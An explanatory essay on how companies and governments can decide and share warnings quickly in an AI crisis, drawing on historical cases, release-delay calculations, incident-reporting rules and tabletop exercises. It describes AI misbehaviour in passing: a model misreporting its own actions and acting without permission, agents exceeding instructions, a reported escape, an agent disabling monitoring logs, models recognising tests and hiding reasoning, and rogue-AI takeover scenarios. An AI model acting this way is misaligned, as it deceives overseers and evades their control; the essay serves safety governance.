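On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He gathered a small committee of advisers, later called ExComm, and kept the discovery secret for six days. Many of the advisers first favoured an air strike. Groups of them wrote the cases for a strike and for a blockade, then exchanged papers and criticised each other's. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. He chose the blockade, which left him free to attack later, and had allies and congressional leaders briefed before he announced it. That December he said that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours.

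ExComm had also planned to attack a Soviet missile site in Cuba if it shot down an American plane. On 27 October a site shot one down, killing the pilot, but Kennedy didn't order the attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy was also lucky. His advisers didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. A default is therefore dangerous if it commits people to escalate.

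The managers who approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger abandoned a safe default. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA in a teleconference not to launch the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior manager told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

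Lund later testified that Thiokol had always been required to show that its rockets were ready to fly, but that night it had to prove that they weren't. The engineers' evidence also looked weaker than it was, because they had plotted temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. The complete record showed damage on all four flights below 18°C and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the objections.

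The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept O-ring damage as normal over years of successful flights, and that the managers weren't simply reckless or breaking rules. An AI company could make the same mistake if it compares each model only with the last one and accepts slightly more misbehaviour every time, so it also needs a fixed limit on misbehaviour.

OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but it couldn't enforce the decision. Four directors voted him out and told Microsoft, the company's largest investor, shortly before the announcement. In public they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said they acted in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within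 five days the company had agreed to bring him back. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode, concluded in 2024 that the board had acted within its authority but had rushed, without warning key stakeholders or fully investigating its concerns.

Kennedy also acted in secret, but he used the time to prepare the people whose support he would need. A safety officer who may someday have to withhold a profitable model should know beforehand which engineers will carry out the order, what the company will tell its staff, and whether the board will support the decision under pressure from investors. Three famous cases can't prove that this kind of preparation works, especially since everyone who studies them already knows the outcomes.

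### What a delay is worth

Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait for warmer weather. An AI company may similarly have to decide whether to release a model now or wait for another test. Suppose waiting costs 3, in any unit, releasing a bad model costs 100, and the test catches 60% of bad models. If there is a 10% chance that the model is bad, waiting prevents an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.60 × 100 = 6, twice what it costs. If the chance is 4%, waiting prevents a loss of only 2.4 and isn't worth it. In general, a company should wait when:

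chance of a bad model × share of bad models the test catches × cost of a bad release > cost of waiting

The break-even chance here is 5%. Advisers often don't need to agree on an exact number. If one puts the chance at 8% and another at 20%, both should want to wait.

The same calculation shows when to stop waiting. If the model passes the test, the chance that it is bad falls from 10% to about 4.3%. A second test that caught 60% of the remaining bad models would prevent an expected loss of about 2.6, which is less than the loss from another delay. Repeating the first test would achieve even less, because it would probably miss the same faults.

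If models recognise the test and it catches only 20% of bad models, the break-even chance rises to 15%. Waiting for this test then achieves little, but an immediate release is no safer than before, so the company should look for a better test or consider not releasing the model at all.

The company pays for the delay, while other people bear much of the harm from a bad release. If the company expects to bear only 30 of the 100 in harm, the delay is worthwhile for it only if the chance of harm is above about 17%. At a 10% chance, it would release a model it should have tested for the public's sake. This is a strong argument against leaving the decision entirely to the company, even if its managers are careful and honest.

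### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a fairly easy decision of this kind: whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking users for permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

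On 28 September the company announced it was holding the model back. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Zeff writes that OpenAI scrapped the release and would work on the safety of later, more capable models instead. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. It had recently disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

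OpenAI lost less by withholding the model than it might have, because its customers already had a recent alternative. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Tests had also found the problem already, so the company didn't have to guess whether a longer delay would reveal one. The decision would have been much harder if a competitor had just released a better model and the only evidence had been one suspicious transcript.

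OpenAI had made a different choice about GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it rated that model Critical for hacking ability, its first such rating for any model, but released it with stronger safeguards. The choices may have differed because a company can block many harmful hacking requests, while users can't easily protect themselves against a model that misreports its own actions. A rule based only on dangerous abilities could therefore have allowed the release of GPT-6.1.

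### Who has the final say

Under OpenAI's written rules, the chief executive or someone he designates makes all final decisions about releases and the risks that remain. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The board can reverse a decision, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the board's safety committee could also stop a release. In an emergency, the advisory group can fast-track its review of a report, but the published rules set no deadline for that review and name no deputy for the chief executive.

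The people making these decisions depend on staff who can assess the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Whoever is right, a chief executive with three days to decide needs to know who will write the assessment.

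Anthropic's 2025 policy gave such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a corporate governance body to approve the release of a model with dangerous abilities, but didn't name the person who would decide. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment as a feature that companies' policies share. These conditions are much less useful if staff don't know whom to call when one is met.

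No US agency has a clear legal power to halt a training run inside a private company, although Amodei has proposed creating one. The president could try to use emergency powers, but the company could challenge the order in court. Under the June executive order, companies can choose whether to give the government early access to new models. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, but this might not stop the company from using the model for research in California.

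Governments have more power to demand information. CPO Magazine reports that a new Illinois law requires companies to report critical safety failures within 72 hours. OpenAI's incident response plan has staff assess how severe an incident is and whether the law requires a report. If the company finishes its investigation before reporting, officials may hear about an escape days after it happened, so the plan should also say who can send an early warning.

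### A one-page procedure

A company or agency could prepare one page for each of the four decisions. The example below covers withholding a model after a worrying test.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Named decider and deputies | The chief executive; after an hour without an answer, the head of safety, then the head of security |
| Safe default | The model stays in its locked test environment |
| Burden of proof | The team that wants the release has to show that it fixed the fault |
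| Recorded dissent | Each adviser writes a recommendation and a probability before the discussion; the board receives all of them |
| Time limit | 72 hours, after which the default continues |
| Review date | 14 days later, with new test results |

Deputies help only if at least one is available when the decision-maker isn't, so the decision-maker and deputies shouldn't all take the same flight. A deputy should also take over from anyone who has been awake all night, since sleep loss impairs judgment.

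It should take fewer people to stop something than to restart it. A duty engineer could pause a training run alone, while only the decider could allow it to resume. Some stops don't need a person. OpenAI's system automatically halts training work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞. Stops take longer when people have to judge an alert. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, and staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm. A real violation could therefore continue for an hour, which is a reason to automate more of the stops.

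Whoever bears the burden of proof needs a standard they can meet. When OpenAI proposed requiring safety documents before training continues, it acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. If the release team has to prove that a model is completely safe, it will never succeed, and managers will look for ways around the rule. A better standard would specify the tests the model has to pass and the highest acceptable failure rate. Decision-makers could still ignore that standard unless a law or contract required them to follow it.

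Advisers should write down their views before they hear the chief executive's, so that they don't simply agree with him. The record also gives advisers some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. After a year, the company can check whether the problems that advisers thought 10% likely occurred about 10% of the time. The company will learn little about predicting catastrophes this way, because none should have occurred, but it can find out who is good at predicting smaller failures.

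A time limit keeps a discussion from dragging on, but people shouldn't treat it as a reason to decide at once. If they have three days, they can spend the first collecting evidence and arguing for different options, as Kennedy's advisers did. The review date makes it easier to agree to a stop, because nobody has to accept the stop indefinitely. A review date matters even more when a company hands work to an AI. After a few months, the staff who used to do that work may have moved on or lost the skill, so the first review should happen while they can still take it back.

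## Sharing information quickly between labs, researchers and officials

Anyone who has to decide quickly what to do about a dangerous model depends on others to report the danger, and those people may work for a competitor. AI companies train their models in similar ways and use much of the same open-source software, so when one finds a serious fault, others may have it too. But the company that finds the fault has little commercial reason to tell them.

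### One warning, hour by hour

Suppose an engineer notices on a Tuesday morning that an AI agent has turned off logging in an open-source monitoring program. She can fix her company's copy within an hour, but four other developers use the same program, and their agents may already be working unmonitored. The times below are illustrative, and the labels show who may see each message.

| Time | Who acts | What they pass on | Label |
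|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | The engineer | What she saw, with the logs, to her company's duty officer | RED |
| 2 hours | The duty officer | A short notice to on-call contacts at the other developers | AMBER+STRICT |
| 8 hours | The other developers | Whether their own logs have gaps | AMBER+STRICT |
| 24 hours | The duty officer | An early warning to the government, with the cause still unknown | AMBER |
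| 3 days | The company's investigators | The cause, a fix and a test for the fault | AMBER |
| Once the developers have installed the fix | The program's maintainers | A public notice | CLEAR |

The two-hour notice could be four sentences long: "An agent turned off logging at 09:10. We have seen this twice and don't know the cause. Check your logs for gaps since Friday. We will send the next update at 18:00." It leaves out the commands the agent used, because an attacker could copy them.

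Each extra approval makes a warning more likely to be late. If five people must approve it in turn and each passes it on promptly 90% of the time, it arrives promptly only about 59% of the time. The company can avoid this by letting the duty officer send the first warning alone, using a template that the lawyers have already approved. The template should include agreed categories, such as "monitoring failed", "weights stolen" or "model attacked an outside system", so that nobody has to argue about terms during an incident.

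The duty officer also needs to know whom to call. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran an exercise in which more than 50 people from governments and companies worked through an imaginary attack on an AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that one benefit was that the agency and the companies found out who their contacts were. A list of posts with phones that somebody answers at night is better than a list of names, since people change jobs and go on holiday. A central hub also saves paperwork, because eleven organisations would need 55 agreements to share with one another directly but only 11 to share through a hub.

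### Handling labels and leaks

The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which computer security teams use worldwide. Recipients may not share a RED message with anyone else. They may share an AMBER+STRICT message with colleagues who need it, and an AMBER message with their organisation's clients as well. They may share a GREEN message within the wider professional community and a CLEAR message with anyone.

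A label only shows people what the sender expects of them. Microsoft gives security firms early details of flaws in its software so they can prepare defences. In March 2012, attack code for one of these flaws appeared on a Chinese website within days of the fix. Microsoft traced the leak to Hangzhou DPTech, a member of the programme, and expelled the firm, but the code was already public.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking a message, the chance of a leak is about 6% with six recipients and 39% with 50. This is a good reason to send the first notice to a few people and keep attack details out of it. But too much secrecy also does harm, because a company that never receives the notice can't check its logs.

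### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after a misunderstanding about the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved an accident or a crime. NASA's analysts remove identifying details and send alerts to people who can fix a hazard. They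 now receive roughly 100,000 reports a year.

These figures show that people will report mistakes if they trust the recipient and benefit from reporting, but not how many crashes the system has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA also can't use the reports to calculate how common a problem is.

Sources would be harder to protect in an AI version of aviation's incident reporting system, because only a few companies train frontier models, while thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft. If a report describes an agent running on tens of thousands of chips, readers may guess which company it came from, and colleagues may guess which engineer wrote it. The organization receiving the reports might have to hold some until a second company sees the same fault, or publish only the test for it.

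### Sharing centres in cybersecurity

Companies in many industries exchange warnings about hackers through *information sharing and analysis centres*, or ISACs. The one for finance, founded in 1999, has about 5,000 member firms. Its staff collect reports from members, remove the source's name if asked, and send out warnings.

Large membership doesn't guarantee much sharing. The US Department of Homeland Security runs an automated system for exchanging technical signs of attacks, such as the internet addresses that hackers use. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of signs shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor stopped taking part. An AI network with six members could lose most of its useful warnings if one company withdrew.

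The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, requires each member to contribute regularly so that none can take information without sharing any. Routine exchanges also help staff learn whose warnings are reliable. An AI company could begin by sharing smaller problems, such as a broken test or a new way to get past a model's safeguards, so that it is already in contact with its rivals if it has to warn them about a disaster.

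### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

AI companies already have a channel for some of this. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, as Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

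- vulnerabilities, such as *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously

Frontier Model Forum members have since exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum reports that this led to concrete improvements, but it hasn't published how many warnings members sent or how long they took to arrive. The agreement isn't public either, and one writer in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The same writer thinks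 company lawyers who would never approve publishing some safety research may still approve sharing it with other labs.

The engineer's warning would fit the first category. It is less clear where a company would put a discovery that a common training method teaches models to hide their reasoning, because nobody has attacked the model and hiding its reasoning may not count as a dangerous capability. Such a discovery could be among the most urgent things to share during the crunch period, so the members should decide now where it belongs.

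Such a warning could also help a rival. If a company reports that a new training method has made its model extremely good at hacking, competitors learn that the method works. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all related to safety and security. But a researcher who has read the warning can't forget it when she returns to other work. The company can reduce this problem by describing the hacking ability and how to test for it, and leaving out the training method unless others need it to protect themselves.

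### Legal cover

Fear of lawsuits also discourages labs from sharing information. A lab that issues a warning admits that something has gone wrong, and competitors who discuss their products may break antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields US companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or one another, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains.

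The engineer's warning would probably qualify because it describes a way to defeat a security control, but a warning that a model lies to its testers might not. The act also doesn't protect exchanges about future competitive plans, so companies couldn't safely rely on it when agreeing to delay their next models.

The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a longer renewal because he wants to add a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Industry groups want the protections to last through 2035, but the current extension ends on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

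Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in sharing during this uncertainty, although it may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Any such effect would hurt AI companies more than banks, because AI companies are still building their sharing networks, while banks have had theirs for decades. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he wants Congress to add newer threats such as *distillation attacks*, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy.

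### The planned US centre

The US government has promised an information-sharing centre for AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

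Using an existing information-sharing centre may be quicker than setting up a new one. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argues for this approach in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It has an obvious interest in the proposal, but it also already has staff, members and working procedures. Its members know more about hackers than about deceptive models, so AI companies would still have to supply expertise.

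Meanwhile, in July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, as Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports. In November, a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The task force did not include CISA, and its absence could make it harder to work with infrastructure operators, according to experts cited in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026).

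An AI company with an urgent warning could therefore have several offices to call and not know which would act. Until the government chooses one, a duty officer can send the same short notice to all of them and ask each to name a person responsible.

### Reporting deadlines and floods of reports

Some reports are compulsory. California's reporting deadline has applied since January 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

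| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York and Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days |

In a fast crunch period, a report that takes fifteen days could arrive after the company has replaced the model it describes. In the earlier scenario with *r* = 1.5, the eighth doubling of software takes 12 days.

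The definitions also leave out some incidents. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The engineer's company might decide that two gaps in a log don't meet that standard, so a voluntary channel is necessary even where the law requires reports.

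The Frontier Model Forum warns against making definitions too broad or reporting deadlines too short. A company that has to explain the cause within days may get it wrong, and companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange creates a legal duty to report. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they benefit from narrow rules, but these problems are real. A law can avoid rushed explanations by requiring the known facts first and the cause later. European data protection law already does this, requiring notice of a breach within 72 hours and allowing further details afterwards.

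Finance has had trouble with too many reports. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, which received about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal 2023. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, investigators followed up a median of 4% of the reports. The rest may still have been useful in later searches. But banks have reason to file when in doubt, because they risk a penalty if they miss a crime and none if they report an innocent customer.

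An AI office could fall behind within days. Suppose six companies each send 50 reports a day and the office can read 80. After five days it has 1,100 unread reports, and if staff read them in order, the next report will wait nearly 14 working days, even if it is a serious warning. Staff need to sort reports by severity on arrival and send routine ones to a database, and somebody has to be ready to act on what they find. In the process for AI incidents published by CISA (2025), staff sort reports before analyzing them in detail, and can then add information from other sources and share the result more widely.

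### Evaluators inside the companies

All these channels depend on a company choosing to share information. *Embedded evaluators* are outside safety assessors who work inside a company, where they can find problems that managers miss or would rather not report. Under Amodei's proposal, they would have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for its competitors.

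Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Their record is mixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time. An evaluator at an AI company has less power than a bank supervisor, so its contract should let it take a serious warning to the board or a government if managers don't respond.

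Evaluators can also have less access than it appears. After METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had investigated OpenAI's July escape, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked the company why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether the investigators had unrestricted access to the agents' logs for the whole operation. An evaluator should publish what access it had along with its findings, because finding no other incidents is weak evidence if half the logs were missing.

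An evaluator that works with several companies may find a fault at one that threatens another, but it can't simply pass on a client's secrets. Its contracts could give the company where it found the fault 24 hours to send its own warning. After that, the evaluator would be allowed to send a version without the company's name or training details.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over their handling of sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the July escape. He says talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details.

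ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter from the three researchers to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that the company's statements about the dismissals would discourage staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

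OpenAI disputes this. It says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also answered the letter with an internal memo.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't specified what the three disclosed, and a researcher could break a reasonable secrecy rule while sincerely trying to help an evaluator. The company has good reasons to enforce such rules. An evaluator's notes might describe how OpenAI protects its model weights, and competitors won't send warnings to a company that can't keep them confidential.

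But the dismissals could discourage sharing even if they were justified. Unless staff know what the three did wrong, a cautious employee will tell METR less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing individuals by publishing its rules for talking to evaluators. The rules might let any safety researcher describe an incident or a model's behaviour without approval, and require a security officer's consent only for listed secrets such as passwords and the design of defences. The officer would have a day to object, and the evaluator would know when something had been withheld.

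The law may not protect an employee who reports a serious danger to a private evaluator such as METR. California protects AI safety staff who report such a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues, but its law doesn't list private evaluators.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, after a summit between their leaders in Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they also scheduled an AI dialogue for November and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

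The governments haven't said publicly what counts as an incident, which office will answer, how soon it must reply, or whether the channel covers an accident inside a private company. American officials can pass on only what they know, and the reports that California requires go to the state's emergency services office. Each side may also hesitate to admit that a model has escaped, because the message would reveal how capable the model is and the other side may suspect a trick.

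A call on a hotline between governments can go unanswered. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The US and the Soviet Union had more success with the link they set up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It carried text, which gave each side time to translate and think. Operators tested it every hour, often by sending passages from literature, so they knew it worked and that somebody was at the other end.

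## Rehearsal exercises and whether they improve real responses

Operators could check the link between Washington and Moscow by sending a test message, but finding out whether officials would know what to do with a real warning requires an exercise. The most common kind is the *tabletop exercise*, a discussion in which participants play decision-makers in an unfolding scenario. Researchers have run more than a hundred about AI, and participants have found many gaps in governments' plans. There is much less evidence that exercises improve responses to real crises, partly because organisations often don't fix the problems they find.

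### How a two-hour exercise runs

RAND, a US research organisation, has an exercise format called "The Day After". According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, its researchers used the format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on computer networks. The AI version usually simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario.

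Ten to 16 people take part, with no preparation. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and each player represents the interests of one post without imitating whoever holds it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that anything the script doesn't mention is the same as today.

In the first turn, an expert tells the players that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. They ask questions, agree on objectives and discuss what to recommend to the president.

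The second turn is set a week later. The attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate. The players decide again what to recommend, then look back at their first decisions. In some sessions they also work backwards from the crisis to what the government could have done to prevent it.

Notetakers record what information, abilities and plans the players wanted. Analysts then compare the notes from several runs and write an *after-action report*, an account of what went well and what went badly.

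### Gaps that players found

In Robot Insurgency, the best response depended on who had attacked. Players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if the attacker was China, but wanted China in an international coalition if the attackers were terrorists. If it was a rogue AI, players needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A group that guessed wrong in the first turn could antagonise the country it needed in the second. Players also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspicious data centres and strengthening the defences of power and water systems.

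Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. Players in only one run pointed out that the AI might have compromised the phone and data networks they would need to coordinate. If a problem comes up in a quarter of runs, an organiser who runs the exercise once has a 75% chance of missing it. Four runs reduce that to 32%, and ten to about 6%.

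*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an imaginary AI model whose developer the government had funded, for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one when they could have been responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost the influence it had gained by funding FlowGPT.

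Other players agreed on the facts but not on what mattered most. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs in which China starts a $200 billion project to build human-level AI within 12 months. An American company then says it already has such a system and asks the government for help. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold China back. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead for an understanding with China. Two hours of discussion are unlikely to settle that disagreement, but a president could learn from it that the advice will depend heavily on which advisers are present.

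*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a RAND scenario in which somebody accidentally releases a virus designed by AI and causes a pandemic. The top priority of the 119 participants was better biological surveillance and early warning. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers a separate set of 26 games about business, society and the economy. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers very quickly.

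Rich Girven, who works on RAND's exercise series, writes that RAND had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios by autumn 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. He says the goal is to prepare people rather than to predict events. Repeated requests for technical expertise and ready-made plans across so many sessions are good evidence that experienced people feel the lack of them, but weaker evidence that having them would solve the problem. RAND also chose the scenarios, and most of the players in Robot Insurgency were analysts. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in its four runs.

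To learn more, Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with new advantages for the players, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. If organisers gave a draft playbook to a randomly chosen half of the groups, they could see whether those groups decided faster or made fewer mistakes. The organisers would need to define what counts as a mistake before the first session.

In another simulation, held in Washington in April 2025, players dealt with ambiguous reports that a company had lost control of an AI. Peter Huang, who took part, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and that it seemed impossible to write one for every threat (Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025)). He is probably right that no plan could cover every threat, but people can still agree in advance on who may stop a training run or which phone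 number to call.

### Games that last longer than one crisis

RAND's format covers about a week of a crisis, while other games cover the race to build powerful AI. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising they had run over four years, in which players led companies and governments. Races between players tended to make the game's world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and theft of AI technology could disrupt a race. These lessons are the facilitators' impressions, not measurements, and they date from before AI was doing much AI research.

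The AI Futures Project has run its own game more than 30 times, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game takes about four hours and works with 8 to 14 people. In the original version, an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war.

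A later version begins in January 2028 with an AI that can work as a remote employee. Players take the roles of the US government, a company's leaders and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of the story, according to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. The facilitator decides what happens when players' plans conflict, and rolls dice if the result is uncertain.

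This format suits the critical period because players can see a small delay in March turn into a large problem in September. The endings are poor forecasts, though, because the starting assumptions probably mattered more than anything the players did. In one session, the humans won easily after a US government that feared an AI takeover led a long pause. In another, China wanted a pause but the US didn't, and the AIs won easily.

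### What the companies rehearse

Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would happen after an AI disaster. They think the most likely disaster is a cyberattack that shuts down banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

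The planning Curi describes is mainly about educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation has little chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. That may be sensible preparation for a company, but it doesn't test whether staff can stop a dangerous model at night. The companies may well practise that too. If so, they could publish short accounts of what went wrong in these exercises, as RAND does, without revealing details of their defences.

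In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) is more suspicious of disaster exercises. He argues that they can work as marketing, because journalists treat important people's worry as evidence of the threat. He doesn't oppose contingency planning, and thinks some exercises are serious research. His criticism applies best to exercises whose organisers publish a frightening story but no list of things to fix.

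### Whether exercises train people

Exercises are clearly useful for finding gaps, but to train people they also have to change what participants know or do afterwards. In 2017 Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies of health emergency exercises. Participants generally came away with more knowledge and confidence, but the studies mostly measured this soon after the exercise, often by asking the participants. People can misjudge how much they have improved, as the programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed.

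The evidence is stronger for debriefs, in which people discuss what they did and how to do it better. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples with 2,136 people, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli found that debriefs improved performance by roughly 20–25% on average. The standardised effect was 0.67, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had a debrief did better than about 75% of those who hadn't. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur found a slightly bigger effect in a larger meta-analysis in 2021.

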